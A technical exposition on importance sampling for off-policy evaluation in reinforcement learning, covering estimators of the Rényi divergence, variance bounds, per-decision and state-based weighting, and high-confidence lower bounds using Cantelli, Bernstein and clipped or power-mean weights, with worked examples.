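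Montenegro and colleagues give Gaussian policies as an example that satisfies the assumption, provided one standard deviation is less than √2 times the other. That condition makes the divergence finite for a constant shift. A single D that covers all pairs of policies also requires a limit on the distance between their means, because exp(Hm²) has no upper limit. Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that D is unknown in practice, and they use estimates of the divergence in their experiments instead.

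### Three ways to estimate it

A learning algorithm without a model has to estimate d_2 from its trajectories. Metelli and colleagues' 2020 journal paper compares three estimators, all of which use N trajectories from the behaviour policy, with weights w_1, …, w_N.

The mean squared weight follows directly from the definition:

(1/N) Σ_i w_i².

The centred estimator uses the fact that the true mean of the weights is 1:

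1 + (1/N) Σ_i (w_i − 1)².

The per-step product ignores the sampled actions and uses only the states along each trajectory, where it computes the divergence between the two policies exactly:

(1/N) Σ_i Π_t d_2(s_{i,t}).

This requires a policy for which d_2(s) is easy to calculate, such as a Gaussian policy or one with a small number of actions.

The constant r_max is the largest ratio π_P(a|s)/π_Q(a|s) over all states and actions. The constant m_4 is the largest value, over all states, of the mean of this ratio's fourth power under the behaviour policy.

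| Estimator | Smallest value | Largest value | Bias | Variance is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared weight | 0 | r_max^(2H) | None | m_4^H / N |
| Centred | 1 | 1 + (r_max^H − 1)² | None | m_4^H / N |
| Per-step product | 1 | d_max^H | Less than d_max^H | d_max^(2H) / N |

(The largest value for the centred estimator assumes that r_max^H is at least 2. The corresponding table in the journal paper leaves out the power H in the largest values, which seems to be a slip, since the per-step product multiplies H factors that can each reach d_max.)

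The mean squared weight can indicate a tiny divergence when the true divergence is huge. If the two policies are far apart, most trajectories from the behaviour policy are very unlikely under the target policy, so their weights are close to zero. If a batch contains only such trajectories, its mean squared weight is also close to zero.

This can happen even with a single choice. In the two-action example, 35% of batches of ten contain no B. Every weight in such a batch is one ninth, so the mean squared weight is 1/81, or 0.012, while the true d_2 is 8.11. For the same batch, the centred estimator gives 1.79 and the per-step product gives 8.11.

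Long trajectories make the divergence hard to estimate from samples. For the Gaussian policies above, the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with mean −Hm²/2 and variance Hm². At a shift of 0.5 over 100 steps, the median weight is about 0.000004, although the mean is 1. A typical batch of 100 trajectories gives a mean squared weight of about 0.01 and a centred estimate of about 2, while the true value is 7 × 10^10. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 2 may be a crude underestimate in such cases. Both estimators are unbiased only because an extremely rare batch would give an enormous value.

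This problem is especially dangerous when an algorithm uses the estimate as a penalty. Moving the target policy far from all the data shrinks every weight, which removes the penalty that should have prevented the move. When all returns are negative, the propensity overfitting described in the first section already pushes the policy away from the data.

The variance of the first two estimators depends on the fourth moment of the weights, which is much larger than the second. In the Gaussian example, the mean of w⁴ is exp(6Hm²), while the square of d_2 is exp(2Hm²). The relative standard deviation of the mean squared weight is therefore about √(exp(4Hm²)/N). At a shift of 0.1 over 100 steps, 1,000 trajectories reduce this to 23%, which is good enough for many purposes. At a shift of 0.2, it takes about 9 million trajectories to reach 100%.

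The fourth moment can be infinite even when d_2 is finite. For Gaussian policies, the fourth moment is finite only if the ratio of the target policy's standard deviation to the behaviour policy's is less than √(4/3), or about 1.15. At a ratio of 1.2, d_2 is finite but both of these estimators have infinite variance.

The per-step product avoids this problem because it never uses the sampled weights. For Gaussian policies with a constant shift, every trajectory gives exactly exp(Hm²), so one trajectory is enough.

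**The bias of the per-step product.** The identity shows where this bias comes from. The true d_2 is the average of Π_t d_2(s_t) over trajectories of the tilted policy, but the estimator averages the same product over trajectories of the behaviour policy. Its bias is

E_Q[Π_t d_2(s_t)] − E_M[Π_t d_2(s_t)].

The two-step example shows that the bias can go in either direction:

| Environment | True d_2 | Average of the per-step product |
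|---|---|---|
| B leads to X, where the policies disagree | 65.7 | 13.9 |
| B leads to Y, where the policies are identical | 8.19 | 60.0 |

In the first case, the behaviour policy reaches X only 10% of the time, while the tilted policy almost always reaches it, so the estimate is nearly five times too low. In the second, the behaviour policy spends most of its time in a state that hardly matters, and the estimate is about seven times too high. More data would not correct either error. The underestimate is more serious for safety, and it arises when the target policy leads the agent into unfamiliar states and disagrees with the behaviour policy there.

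The bias disappears in a few cases. With a single step, the only state is the starting state, whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy. The same holds over many steps if actions don't affect later states. The estimator is also unbiased when d_2(s) is the same in every state, as in the Gaussian example.

Reweighting the behaviour policy's trajectories to match the tilted policy removes the bias, but the resulting estimator is the mean squared weight, with all its variance. This is because the required weight is w(τ)²/Π_t d_2(s_t), and multiplying it by the per-step product Π_t d_2(s_t) leaves w(τ)².

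**Which one to use.** Metelli and colleagues recommend the per-step product roughly when

(1 + 1/N) d_max^(2H) < m_4^H / N.

The left side is an upper bound on the mean squared error of the per-step product, and the right side is an upper bound on the variance of the other two. In the Gaussian example, the rule favors the per-step product for up to about 50 trajectories at a shift of 0.1, and up to about 9 million at a shift of 0.2. The rule is only a rough guide because it compares upper bounds rather than actual errors. The per-step product is exact in the Gaussian example, so it is better at any N. In the two-step example, its error never shrinks as N grows, while the mean squared weight converges to the true value.

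Metelli and colleagues also found that a penalty based on d_2, whether exact or estimated, tended to be too conservative in practice. They suggest replacing d_2/N with the sum of the squared self-normalised weights, Σ_i w_i²/(Σ_i w_i)². This sum lies between 1/N, when all weights are equal, and 1, when one trajectory has all the weight, so the implied d_2 never exceeds N, however far apart the policies are. It also does badly on the batch of ten samples without a B, where all the weights are equal and the implied d_2 is therefore 1, the value for two identical policies.

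## How the divergence bounds the variance of the estimate

The importance sampling estimate is right on average, so its variance determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. The exponentiated divergence d_2 gives an upper limit on that variance. Let f(τ) be the return, ‖f‖∞ its largest absolute value and J = E_P[f] the target policy's expected return. (The result holds for any other bounded function of the trajectory too.) For N independent trajectories from the behaviour policy,

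Var[(1/N) Σ w_i f_i] = (1/N) Var_Q[w f], because the samples are independent,

= (1/N) (E_Q[w²f²] − J²), because the mean of wf is J,

≤ (1/N) E_Q[w²f²], dropping J²,

≤ (1/N) ‖f‖²∞ E_Q[w²], replacing f² by its largest value,

= **‖f‖²∞ d_2(P‖Q) / N**.

The two inequalities are where the bound loses accuracy. In the two-action example, where ‖f‖∞ is 1, the values per sample are:

| | Samples from the behaviour policy | Samples from the target policy |
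|---|---|---|
| Exact variance | 5.89 | 0.15 |
| After dropping J² | 6.48 | 0.75 |
| After replacing f² by 1 | 8.11 | 1 |

The bound is 1.4 times the true variance for the behaviour policy's data but 6.6 times the true variance for direct samples, so it is a poor guide to how much variance the change of policy adds.

A cruder bound uses only the largest possible weight, w_max. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) applies Popoviciu's inequality, which states that a quantity confined to a range of width b has variance at most b²/4. When returns lie between 0 and ‖f‖∞, the variance of the estimate is therefore at most ‖f‖²∞ w_max²/(4N), or 20.25 per sample in the example. The gap between this bound and the one based on d_2 grows quickly with the horizon, because this bound contains w_max², while d_2 never exceeds w_max.

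### Returns without an upper limit

If rewards contain normally distributed noise, ‖f‖∞ is infinite and the bound is useless. The 2020 journal paper by Metelli and colleagues covers this case with Hölder's inequality, which separates the mean of a product into two factors. For any α above 1,

E_Q[w²f²] ≤ (E_Q[w^(2α)])^(1/α) · (E_Q[|f|^(2α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The moment identity E_Q[w^(2α)] = d_2α^(2α−1) turns the first factor into a Rényi divergence of order 2α, so

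Var ≤ (1/N) ‖f‖²_{Q,p} · d_2α(P‖Q)^(2−1/α), with p = 2α/(α−1).

Here ‖f‖_{Q,p} is (E_Q[|f|^p])^(1/p), an average size of the return that gives extra influence to large values. As α approaches 1, p tends to infinity and the bound reduces to the original one. At α = 2, the return needs only a finite fourth moment, but the weights must have one too. For normal distributions of equal variance whose means differ by m standard deviations, the divergence factor rises from exp(m²) in the original bound to exp(3m²) at α = 2.

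The general version can be tighter even for bounded returns if large ones are rare. Suppose the return is 1 on one in a thousand of the behaviour policy's trajectories and 0 otherwise, and m is 1. The original bound is 2.72/N. At α = 2, the general version has a divergence factor of 20.1 and a return factor of √0.001, or 0.032, so its bound is 0.64/N.

### Effective sample size

Since the effective sample size is N/d_2, the original bound can also be written as

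Var ≤ ‖f‖²∞ / (effective sample size).

An average of n direct samples has a variance of at most ‖f‖²∞/n, so the two bounds agree when n is the effective sample size. These bounds are worst cases, and the actual variances can differ by a quite different ratio. In the two-action example, ten samples from the behaviour policy have an effective sample size of 1.23. The exact variances are 5.89 for the plain estimator and 0.15 for direct sampling, so the plain estimator with ten samples has the same variance as only 0.26 direct samples.

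The effective sample size was originally a rule for the self-normalised estimator. Metelli and colleagues trace it to a 1992 work by Kong, who defined it as the number of direct samples that would give about the same variance. In large samples, the self-normalised estimator has variance

(1/N) E_Q[w²(f − J)²] = (1/N) E_P[w (f − J)²].

If the weight and the squared deviation (f − J)² are uncorrelated under the target policy, the mean of their product is the product of their means, d_2 · Var_P[f]. The N samples are then equivalent to exactly N/d_2 direct samples. In the example, the self-normalised estimator's large-sample variance is 1.30, so ten samples are equivalent to 1.17 direct ones, close to the 1.23 given by N/d_2.

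The formula does not include returns, so its value is the same for every reward function. This is convenient because one number describes a dataset and a target policy, but that number can be very inaccurate when returns and weights are strongly related.

### How weights and returns go together

The exact variance of the plain estimator shows this relationship. Rewriting E_Q[w²f²] as an average over the target policy's trajectories gives

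N · Var = d_2 · E_P[f²] + Cov_P(w, f²) − J².

The covariance is positive when trajectories with large returns also have large weights, meaning that the behaviour policy rarely produces them. It is negative when the behaviour policy produces those trajectories more often than the target policy does, but the bound has to hold in the worst case.

Subtracting a baseline from every return, as described in the first section, changes the products of weights and returns that the estimator averages, so it can greatly affect the variance. In the extreme case where every return is 1, the plain estimator still has a variance of (d_2 − 1)/N, even though the returns do not vary. Subtracting a baseline of 1 reduces this variance to zero.

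This also offers an easy improvement to the bound. If returns lie between a and b, subtracting the midpoint reduces their largest absolute value to (b − a)/2, so

Var ≤ (b − a)² d_2(P‖Q) / (4N).

For returns between 0 and 1, subtracting the midpoint, 0.5, reduces the variance bound to a quarter of its original value. In the two-action example, the bound falls from 8.11 to 2.03 per sample, and the exact variance falls from 5.89 to 1.95. The best baseline reduces the variance further, but finding it requires data, while the midpoint requires only the range of possible returns.

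### Sampling policies that beat the target policy

The bound is smallest when the behaviour and target policies are identical, which might suggest that sampling from the target policy is the best way to evaluate it. It usually isn't. Importance sampling began in simulation research as a way to reduce variance by choosing where to sample, and Herman Kahn gave the ideal choice in a 1950 paper on neutron attenuation. For returns that are never negative, it is

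Q*(τ) = P(τ) f(τ) / J.

The weight P/Q* is then J/f(τ), so the weight times the return equals J on every trajectory. The variance is therefore zero, and one sample is enough. In the two-action example, the target policy sometimes produces the outcome in which B's return is 0, but Q* never does. This makes d_2(P‖Q*) infinite, so the bound is infinite even though the variance is zero.

Metelli, Meta and Restelli (2023), in *On the Relation between Policy Improvement and Off-Policy Minimum-Variance Policy Evaluation*, derive a formula for the second moment in terms of Q*. Weight times return is P(τ)f(τ)/Q(τ), or J · Q*(τ)/Q(τ), so

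Var = (J²/N) · (d_2(Q*‖Q) − 1).

This expression for the variance is exact. The variance depends on the divergence of the behaviour policy from Q*, rather than from the target policy. Q* is close to the target policy's trajectory distribution P only if the target policy's returns vary little relative to their mean J, since d_2(Q*‖P) = 1 + Var_P[f]/J².

Nobody can use Q* directly, because its formula contains J, the unknown quantity. There may also be no policy that produces Q*, because a policy controls the agent's actions but not the environment's response. In the example, the agent would have to make B succeed every time. The best available policy raises the probability of B from 0.9 to 0.942. This lowers the variance from 0.152 under the target policy to 0.138, a 9% reduction, and raises d_2(P‖Q) from 1 to 1.03.

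The gains are much larger when the return depends on rare events. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) illustrates this with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 1 in 32,000. Sampling from N(0, 4), which has twice the standard deviation, produces such values far more often. This reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 350, while d_2 rises from 1 to 1.51.

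Q* gives more weight to trajectories with high returns, and its expected return exceeds J by Var_P[f]/J. Metelli, Meta and Restelli therefore propose improving a policy by looking for a low-variance sampling policy and adopting it as the next target policy. When they restrict the search to distributions that a policy can produce, their guarantee for order 2 covers the mean squared return rather than the mean return. Their algorithm nevertheless learned well on four simulated control tasks. On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it reached the best performance even with batches of 11 trajectories, while an earlier algorithm with a divergence penalty did worse as batches shrank. The paper reports returns, so the experiments don't directly show how much the variance fell.

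**Estimating gradients.** Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, apply the idea to the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. Each trajectory contributes a vector g(τ), and the ideal sampling distribution is proportional to P(τ)‖g(τ)‖, where ‖g(τ)‖ is the vector's length. Some variance usually remains, because vectors of the same length can point in different directions. Papini and colleagues prove that switching from the target policy to a behaviour policy Q lowers the variance of a single-trajectory estimate by exactly

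Var_P[‖g‖] − Z² χ²(Q*‖Q), where Z = E_P[‖g‖].

This expression is zero when Q = P, so Q reduces the variance exactly when its χ² divergence from the ideal is smaller than the target policy's.

The χ² divergence is hard to minimise from data, so the paper's algorithm minimises the KL divergence instead and samples some trajectories from the target policy as a precaution. The guarantee for this mixture is much weaker. Even with a perfect fit, it ensures a reduction in variance only if the mean of ‖g‖² exceeds 10Z². In the paper's example, one trajectory has probability θ and a gradient of 1 or −1, and the only other trajectory has a gradient of 0. The guarantee requires θ to be below 0.1, although always sampling the first trajectory would remove the variance at any θ.

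In a two-step control problem with a budget of 100 trajectories, the largest average reduction reported is 4.04 for the widest target policy (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 6.07) and 0.59 for a narrower one. These are the best of many configurations, so they probably overstate the typical gain, and several other listed results have intervals that include zero. Most of the best results also came from reusing the trajectories used to fit the behaviour policy, which introduces some bias.

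**Choosing one action at a time.** Goodall and colleagues build on a rule by Liu and Zhang (2024) that adjusts the probability of each action separately:

π_Q(a|s) ∝ π_P(a|s) · √(E_P[G² | s, a]),

where G is the discounted return from that point on. The rule favors actions that lead to returns of large size. It is optimal if the agent uses it for one step and follows the target policy afterwards. Goodall and colleagues prove that using it at every step never gives more variance than sampling the target policy, provided the mean squared returns are known and the weights are exact. The variance is strictly lower unless those mean squared returns are the same for all the actions the target policy may take.

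The practical version of the method estimates the mean squared returns with a neural network and truncates large weights, so the theorem no longer applies. The experiments added this version to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and again compared final returns rather than measured variances, using simulated robots over ten runs. With one truncation setting, the average return of a four-legged robot rose from 1,106 to 1,690. The same setting made almost no difference to a running robot in one configuration (3,431 against 3,425), but raised its return from 3,527 to 4,749 in another.

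Low-variance sampling requires that the agent can still choose how to collect data, so it cannot help with existing medical records. It can also be dangerous outside a simulator. If a crash gives a return of −100 and every other trajectory gives 0, the sampling distribution that minimizes variance consists entirely of crashes.

### Weighting each reward separately

With a fixed dataset, a different estimator may still reduce the variance. A reward at step t cannot depend on actions after t, so their probability ratios only add noise to its weight. Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and her co-authors introduced in 2000, leaves them out:

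(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t w_t(τ_i) r_{i,t}, where w_t(τ) = Π_{k≤t} π_P(a_k|s_k)/π_Q(a_k|s_k).

The estimator stays unbiased because the omitted ratios have a mean of 1, whatever happened before them.

Metelli and colleagues bound its variance with the divergences between trajectory prefixes. Let P_t and Q_t be the distributions of everything up to and including the action at step t, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward at any step. The second moment of the estimator for one trajectory is at most R_max² times the mean of (Σ_t γ^t w_t)². Expanding the square gives products w_t w_u. If u is later than t, then w_u is w_t times some further ratios whose mean is 1, so the mean of w_t w_u is the mean of w_t², which is d_2(P_t‖Q_t). Collecting the terms gives

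Var ≤ (R_max²/N) Σ_t c_t d_2(P_t‖Q_t),

with c_t = γ^t(γ^t + γ^(t+1) − 2γ^H)/(1 − γ), or 2H − 2t − 1 if there is no discounting. The largest coefficients multiply the earliest prefixes, which have the smallest divergences.

**The effect of discounting.** Let d_max again be the largest per-state value of d_2. The divergence of a prefix grows at most like d_max^t, while c_t shrinks like γ^(2t). If

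d_max < 1/γ²,

the terms shrink faster than the divergences grow, and the bound stays finite however long the horizon is. At d_max = 1/γ² it grows in proportion to H, and above that it grows exponentially. The corresponding bound for the plain estimator grows exponentially whenever d_max exceeds 1.

For Gaussian policies of equal width, the condition limits the shift between their means to 0.46 standard deviations at γ = 0.9 and 0.14 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99 and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the infinite-horizon bound is only twice its value for samples drawn directly from the target policy. For a deterministic treatment rule, the condition requires doctors to choose the rule's action with a probability above γ² in every state, which is 81% at γ = 0.9 and 98% at γ = 0.99.

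Without discounting, per-decision weighting lowers the bound, but the bound still grows exponentially. Over 100 steps with a shift of 0.5, the weighting reduces it by a factor of about 275, to 2.6 × 10^12 times R_max²/N.

Metelli and colleagues prove that the per-decision weights never have more variance than the full trajectory weight, but they also construct an environment in which the per-decision estimate has more variance than the full-trajectory estimate. The environment has three states and no discounting. In s_1, the only action gives a reward of 1 and leads to s_2. In s_2, action a_1 gives a reward of 0 and a_2 gives −1, and both lead to s_3, where the run ends. The behaviour policy picks a_1 and a_2 equally often, and the target policy picks a_1 with probability q.

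| Action in s_2 | Return | Trajectory weight | Plain estimate | Per-decision estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 1 | 2q | 2q | 1 |
| a_2 | 0 | 2(1 − q) | 0 | 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1 |

Both estimators have the correct mean, q. The plain estimator's variance is q² and the per-decision estimator's is (1 − q)², so the plain one has lower variance when q is below 1/2. At q = 0.1 the variances are 0.01 and 0.81. The plain estimator adds the rewards first, so the −1 cancels the 1 and the large weight of 1.8 multiplies zero, while the per-decision estimator applies that weight to the −1 alone.

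The bounds rank the estimators in the wrong order here. With R_max = 1 and d_2 = 1.64, the per-decision bound is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1.64 = 4.64, while the plain bound is 6.56 if we know only that the return is at most 2 in absolute value.

The cancellation may be uncommon in practice. Metelli and colleagues measured lower variance with per-decision weighting on both cart-pole and inverted pendulum, another balancing task. When they cut the batch from 100 trajectories to 20, only the per-decision version still learned cart-pole fully. On inverted pendulum, the per-decision version had trouble escaping a mediocre solution, and smaller batches helped, perhaps because the extra noise increased exploration.

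### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Per-decision weighting still multiplies ratios for every action before a reward. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it doesn't matter how the agent got there. We can therefore weight it by how much more often the target policy takes that action in that state at that time:

[P(s_t = s) / Q(s_t = s)] · [π_P(a|s) / π_Q(a|s)].

This weight is the average of the trajectory weights over all the behaviour policy's trajectories that pass through s and a at step t. Averaging, like any merging of outcomes, cannot increase d_2. It can reduce d_2 greatly, for example when actions don't affect later states, because both policies then visit every state equally often and only the current action's ratio remains. For Gaussian policies with a shift of 0.5, the second moment of the weight is then 1.28 at every step, compared with 7 × 10^10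 for the weight of a 100-step trajectory.

But the agent has to estimate the ratio of visit probabilities, because it depends on the environment. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) estimates it for long-running problems, using the average frequency of visits over time. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, treat a fixed horizon and work forward one step at a time. They start from the observed frequencies of the initial states, which don't depend on the policy. At each later step, they estimate how often the target policy would move from one state to another by weighting each observed move by a single action ratio. They then multiply these estimates by the previous step's visit probabilities to get the current step's.

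In the earlier example where B leads to state X, the behaviour policy reaches X 10% of the time. Each of those moves has a ratio of 9, so the estimated probability of reaching X under the target policy is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is the correct value.

Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the mean squared error grows no faster than H³ if the largest ratios of action and visit probabilities stay fixed. This condition fails if an agent can reach some state only by choosing B at every step, because the ratio for that state is then 9^t and the exponential growth returns. The method also relies on different trajectories passing through the same states. If the state has to include the agent's entire history, trajectories merge too rarely for the averaging to help, and no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general.

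Even exact ratios don't guarantee a lower variance than the plain estimator's. In the three-state environment, both policies always visit s_2, so the state-based weights equal the per-decision weights, and the variance is (1 − q)² with either.

Bossens and Thomas suggest omitting action ratios from the product for states where the choice of action hardly matters. This lowers the exponent in their variance bound from H to the largest number of remaining states in any trajectory, but wrongly omitting a state biases the estimate. Estimated visit ratios can also introduce bias, which a variance bound doesn't cover. Trajectory weights, by contrast, are exact if both policies are known.

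## From a variance bound to a guarantee on performance

A variance bound limits how much an estimate typically differs from the true value, but a safety guarantee requires a number that the target policy's expected return J exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual method is to estimate J and subtract a margin, so the problem is how large the margin must be.

Such a lower bound fails when a rare trajectory with a high return and a very large weight makes the estimate much too high. The bounds below hold for a target policy chosen without looking at the data. A later section covers policies optimised on the same data.

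### Cutting off the largest weighted returns

Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for averages of bounded quantities. If every weighted return X_i = w_i R_i lies between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J ≥ (1/N) Σ X_i − b √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

Thomas and colleagues applied this to their 100,000 mountain car trajectories, whose average weighted return was 0.191. The 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, although no return can be below 0. An empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance and divides b by N instead of √N, gave −129,703. (Both figures imply a b of about 1.5 × 10^9, somewhat less than the 10^9.4 stated in the paper.)

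Their solution was to replace each X_i with Y_i = min(X_i, c) for some threshold c. The weighted returns are never negative, so cutting off large values can only lower their mean, and any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on J. This gives

J ≥ (1/N) Σ Y_i − √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(N−1)),

where V is the sample variance of the Y_i. The threshold c has taken the place of b. A high threshold enlarges the last term, while a low one removes too much of the average. The theorem requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data in the bound, so the algorithm uses one twentieth of the trajectories to pick c and the rest to compute the bound. On mountain car, the best threshold was around 100, which shrinks the last term to about 0.009. The resulting lower bound was 0.154. An older inequality by Anderson, which depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest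 possible one, gave 0.055.

The second test used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. An agent chooses between two classes of advertisement, up to 20 times per user, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The behaviour policy's true return was about 0.0765 and the target policy's was about 0.086, 12% higher. Two million trajectories gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just enough to show an improvement, and another three million raised it to 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then ran the target policy for a further million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip). The chance that at least one of these three bounds fails could be as high as 15%.

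Few applications can supply millions of trajectories. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives this as the reason for developing approximate confidence bounds, which need less data but do not strictly guarantee the stated probability.

### A margin based on the divergence

For Gaussian policies, there is often no finite b. With equal widths and means m standard deviations apart, the weight exp(mx − m²/2) has no upper limit. Bernstein's inequality also has a version for unbounded quantities, but it requires the kth moment to grow no faster than k! times the kth power of some constant. Here the kth moment of the weights is exp(k(k−1)m²/2), which is finite for every k but eventually outgrows any such limit, so neither inequality applies.

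Metelli and colleagues therefore turned to Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite variance. Let X be any random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². For any positive λ and t,

Pr(X − μ ≥ λ) ≤ E[(X − μ + t)²]/(λ + t)² = (σ² + t²)/(λ + t)²,

because the squared ratio is at least 1 whenever X − μ ≥ λ. The right side is smallest at t = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives

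λ = σ √((1−δ)/δ).

If X is the importance sampling estimate, the previous section's variance bound limits σ² to ‖f‖²∞ d_2/N. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**J ≥ (1/N) Σ w_i f_i − ‖f‖∞ √((1−δ) d_2(P‖Q) / (δN))**.

The margin grows with the square root of d_2, and an algorithm can compute it from the two policies when d_2 has a closed form. The margin applies even when the weights have no upper limit.

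In the two-action example, the target policy's true return is 0.77 and the behaviour policy's is 0.53. To show an improvement with 95% confidence when the estimate is exactly right, the margin must be below 0.24. With d_2 = 8.11, Cantelli's inequality requires about 2,700 samples, or 670 after subtracting the midpoint of 0.5 from every reward, as in the previous section. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,100, because the largest weight is only 9. Longer trajectories favour Cantelli's inequality. If the agent faces the same choice twice, decides independently each time, and the return keeps the same range, Hoeffding's requirement grows by a factor of 81 because it depends on the square of the largest weight, while Cantelli's depends on d_2 and grows by a factor of 8.11.

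### Clipping the weights

The disadvantage of Cantelli's inequality is that its margin grows roughly like 1/√δ as δ shrinks. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million therefore multiplies the margin by about 230. With Hoeffding's inequality, the factor would be about 2.1, because the margin depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ).

Clipping recovers this better dependence. The clipped estimator replaces each weight w with min(w, M), which limits every term to M‖f‖∞, so Bernstein's inequality applies. Clipping also introduces bias, which is at most ‖f‖∞ d_2/M. It removes w − M from weights above M and leaves the others unchanged, so the amount removed is never more than w²/M, which has mean d_2/M.

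The margin then has three parts, where L stands for ln(1/δ):

‖f‖∞ [ √(2 d_2 L/N) + 2ML/(3N) + d_2/M ].

The first two come from Bernstein's inequality and the third is the bias. The last two are equal when

M = √(3N d_2/(2L)),

and with this threshold the margin becomes

**‖f‖∞ (2 + √3) √(2 d_2 ln(1/δ) / (3N))**.

For ‖f‖∞ = 1 and d_2 = e, which corresponds to Gaussian policies one standard deviation apart at a single step, or 0.1 apart at each of 100 steps, the two bounds compare as follows:

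| | Margin with N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | Margin with N = 1,000, δ = 0.001 | Trajectories for a margin of 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Trajectories for a margin of 0.1, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli | 0.23 | 1.65 | 5,200 | 270,000 |
| Clipped weights | 0.27 | 0.42 | 7,600 | 17,400 |

Cantelli's margin is smaller for any δ above about 0.03. At δ = 0.001, it is larger than the largest possible return.

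The clipped bound can be tightened. Because w − M never exceeds w²/(4M), the bias is at most a quarter of the value above. With half the threshold, the factor 2 + √3 becomes 1 + √3 and the margins shrink to 0.20 and 0.31, which makes clipping better at both confidence levels.

Clipping rarely has any effect. At δ = 0.05, the first threshold is about 37, and for single-step Gaussian policies one standard deviation apart, only 2% of batches of 1,000 contain a weight that large. Clipping still matters for a 95% guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the worst few percent of batches.

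Metelli and colleagues nevertheless decided against clipping in their learning algorithms. The threshold depends on δ, so the user has to fix the confidence level in advance. More importantly, a clipped weight stays at M when the target policy changes slightly, so its trajectory contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Rare outcomes that ruin an estimate

In *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) proved that the plain estimator's error can have the 1/√δ dependence that Cantelli's inequality gives, so a sharper inequality could not remove it in general. The possible returns in their construction are 1, −1 and 0. Each policy produces 1 as often as −1, so the true expected return is 0.

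Suppose the behaviour policy produces a nonzero return once in a million trajectories, and the target policy does so 1,310 times as often. Then d_2 is about 2.7, as in the table. A batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing a nonzero return. If it does, that trajectory has a weight of 1,310, and the estimate is 1.31 or −1.31. An error this large has probability 0.001, and Cantelli's margin at δ = 0.001 is 1.65, which is not much larger.

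In general, for any δ below 1/e and a large enough N, there is a pair of distributions for which the plain estimator's error is at least

‖f‖∞ √((d_2 − 1)/(eδN))

with probability at least δ. The self-normalised estimator does only slightly better. In the example, its estimate is 0.57 or −0.57, and the general result guarantees an error at least half as large as the plain estimator's formula once N is at least (d_2 − 1)/δ. Clipping at the threshold for δ = 0.001, which is about 24, reduces the error to 0.024.

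These are worst cases, and the construction uses a different pair of distributions for each N and δ. For a fixed pair of policies with a finite number of actions and a fixed horizon, the weights are bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a better bound than Cantelli's once δ is small enough. But a user who knows only d_2 cannot rule out the worst case.

### A limit for every estimator

Metelli, Russo and Restelli also found how much any estimator could improve on this. Suppose outcome A occurs in 0.62% of the behaviour policy's trajectories and 10.9% of the target policy's, which makes d_2 equal to e. A has a return of 1 in one problem and −1 in another. All other outcomes have a return of 0, so J is 0.109 in the first problem and −0.109 in the second.

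About 0.2% of batches of 1,000 contain no A. Those batches look the same in both problems, so any estimator gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.109 in one of them. An error this large therefore has a probability of at least 0.1% in at least one of the problems. The same calculation at δ = 0.05 gives an error of 0.065. The clipped margins of 0.31 and 0.20 are about three times these values, so there is limited room for improvement.

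The general theorem states that for δ below 1/4, d_2 of at least 3 and N of at least ln(1/δ), every estimator has some problem in which its error is at least

(‖f‖∞/√6) √(d_2 ln(1/δ)/N)

with probability at least δ. One step of the proof uses an inequality for the logarithm in the wrong direction. Correcting it lowers the constant by a factor of at most √2 and leaves the rate unchanged (for small δ, N must also be slightly larger).

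Therefore, no correction to the weights can remove the dependence on d_2 in the worst case. If d_2 grows exponentially with the horizon, so does the number of trajectories needed. But the theorem treats a whole trajectory as a single outcome, so the state-based weights from the previous section can still do better.

### Power-mean weights

Clipping reaches the best possible rate but has flat regions where the gradient is zero. Metelli, Russo and Restelli sought a smooth alternative, and replaced each weight by a power mean of w and 1:

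w_{λ,s} = ((1 − λ) w^s + λ)^(1/s), with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0 this is the original weight, and at λ = 1 every weight is 1. When s is negative, the result cannot exceed λ^(1/s). The simplest case is s = −1, the harmonic mean, which Metelli, Russo and Restelli had introduced in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2021):

w_λ = w/(1 − λ + λw).

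This weight is always below 1/λ. It equals 1 when w = 1, so the estimator stays unbiased if the two policies are identical.

The best λ balances bias against the size of the largest weights, much as the clipping threshold does. For s = −1, the 2025 paper uses λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(d_2 N)). If N is at least 2 ln(1/δ)/d_2, the margin is

(7/3) ‖f‖∞ √(2 d_2 ln(1/δ)/N).

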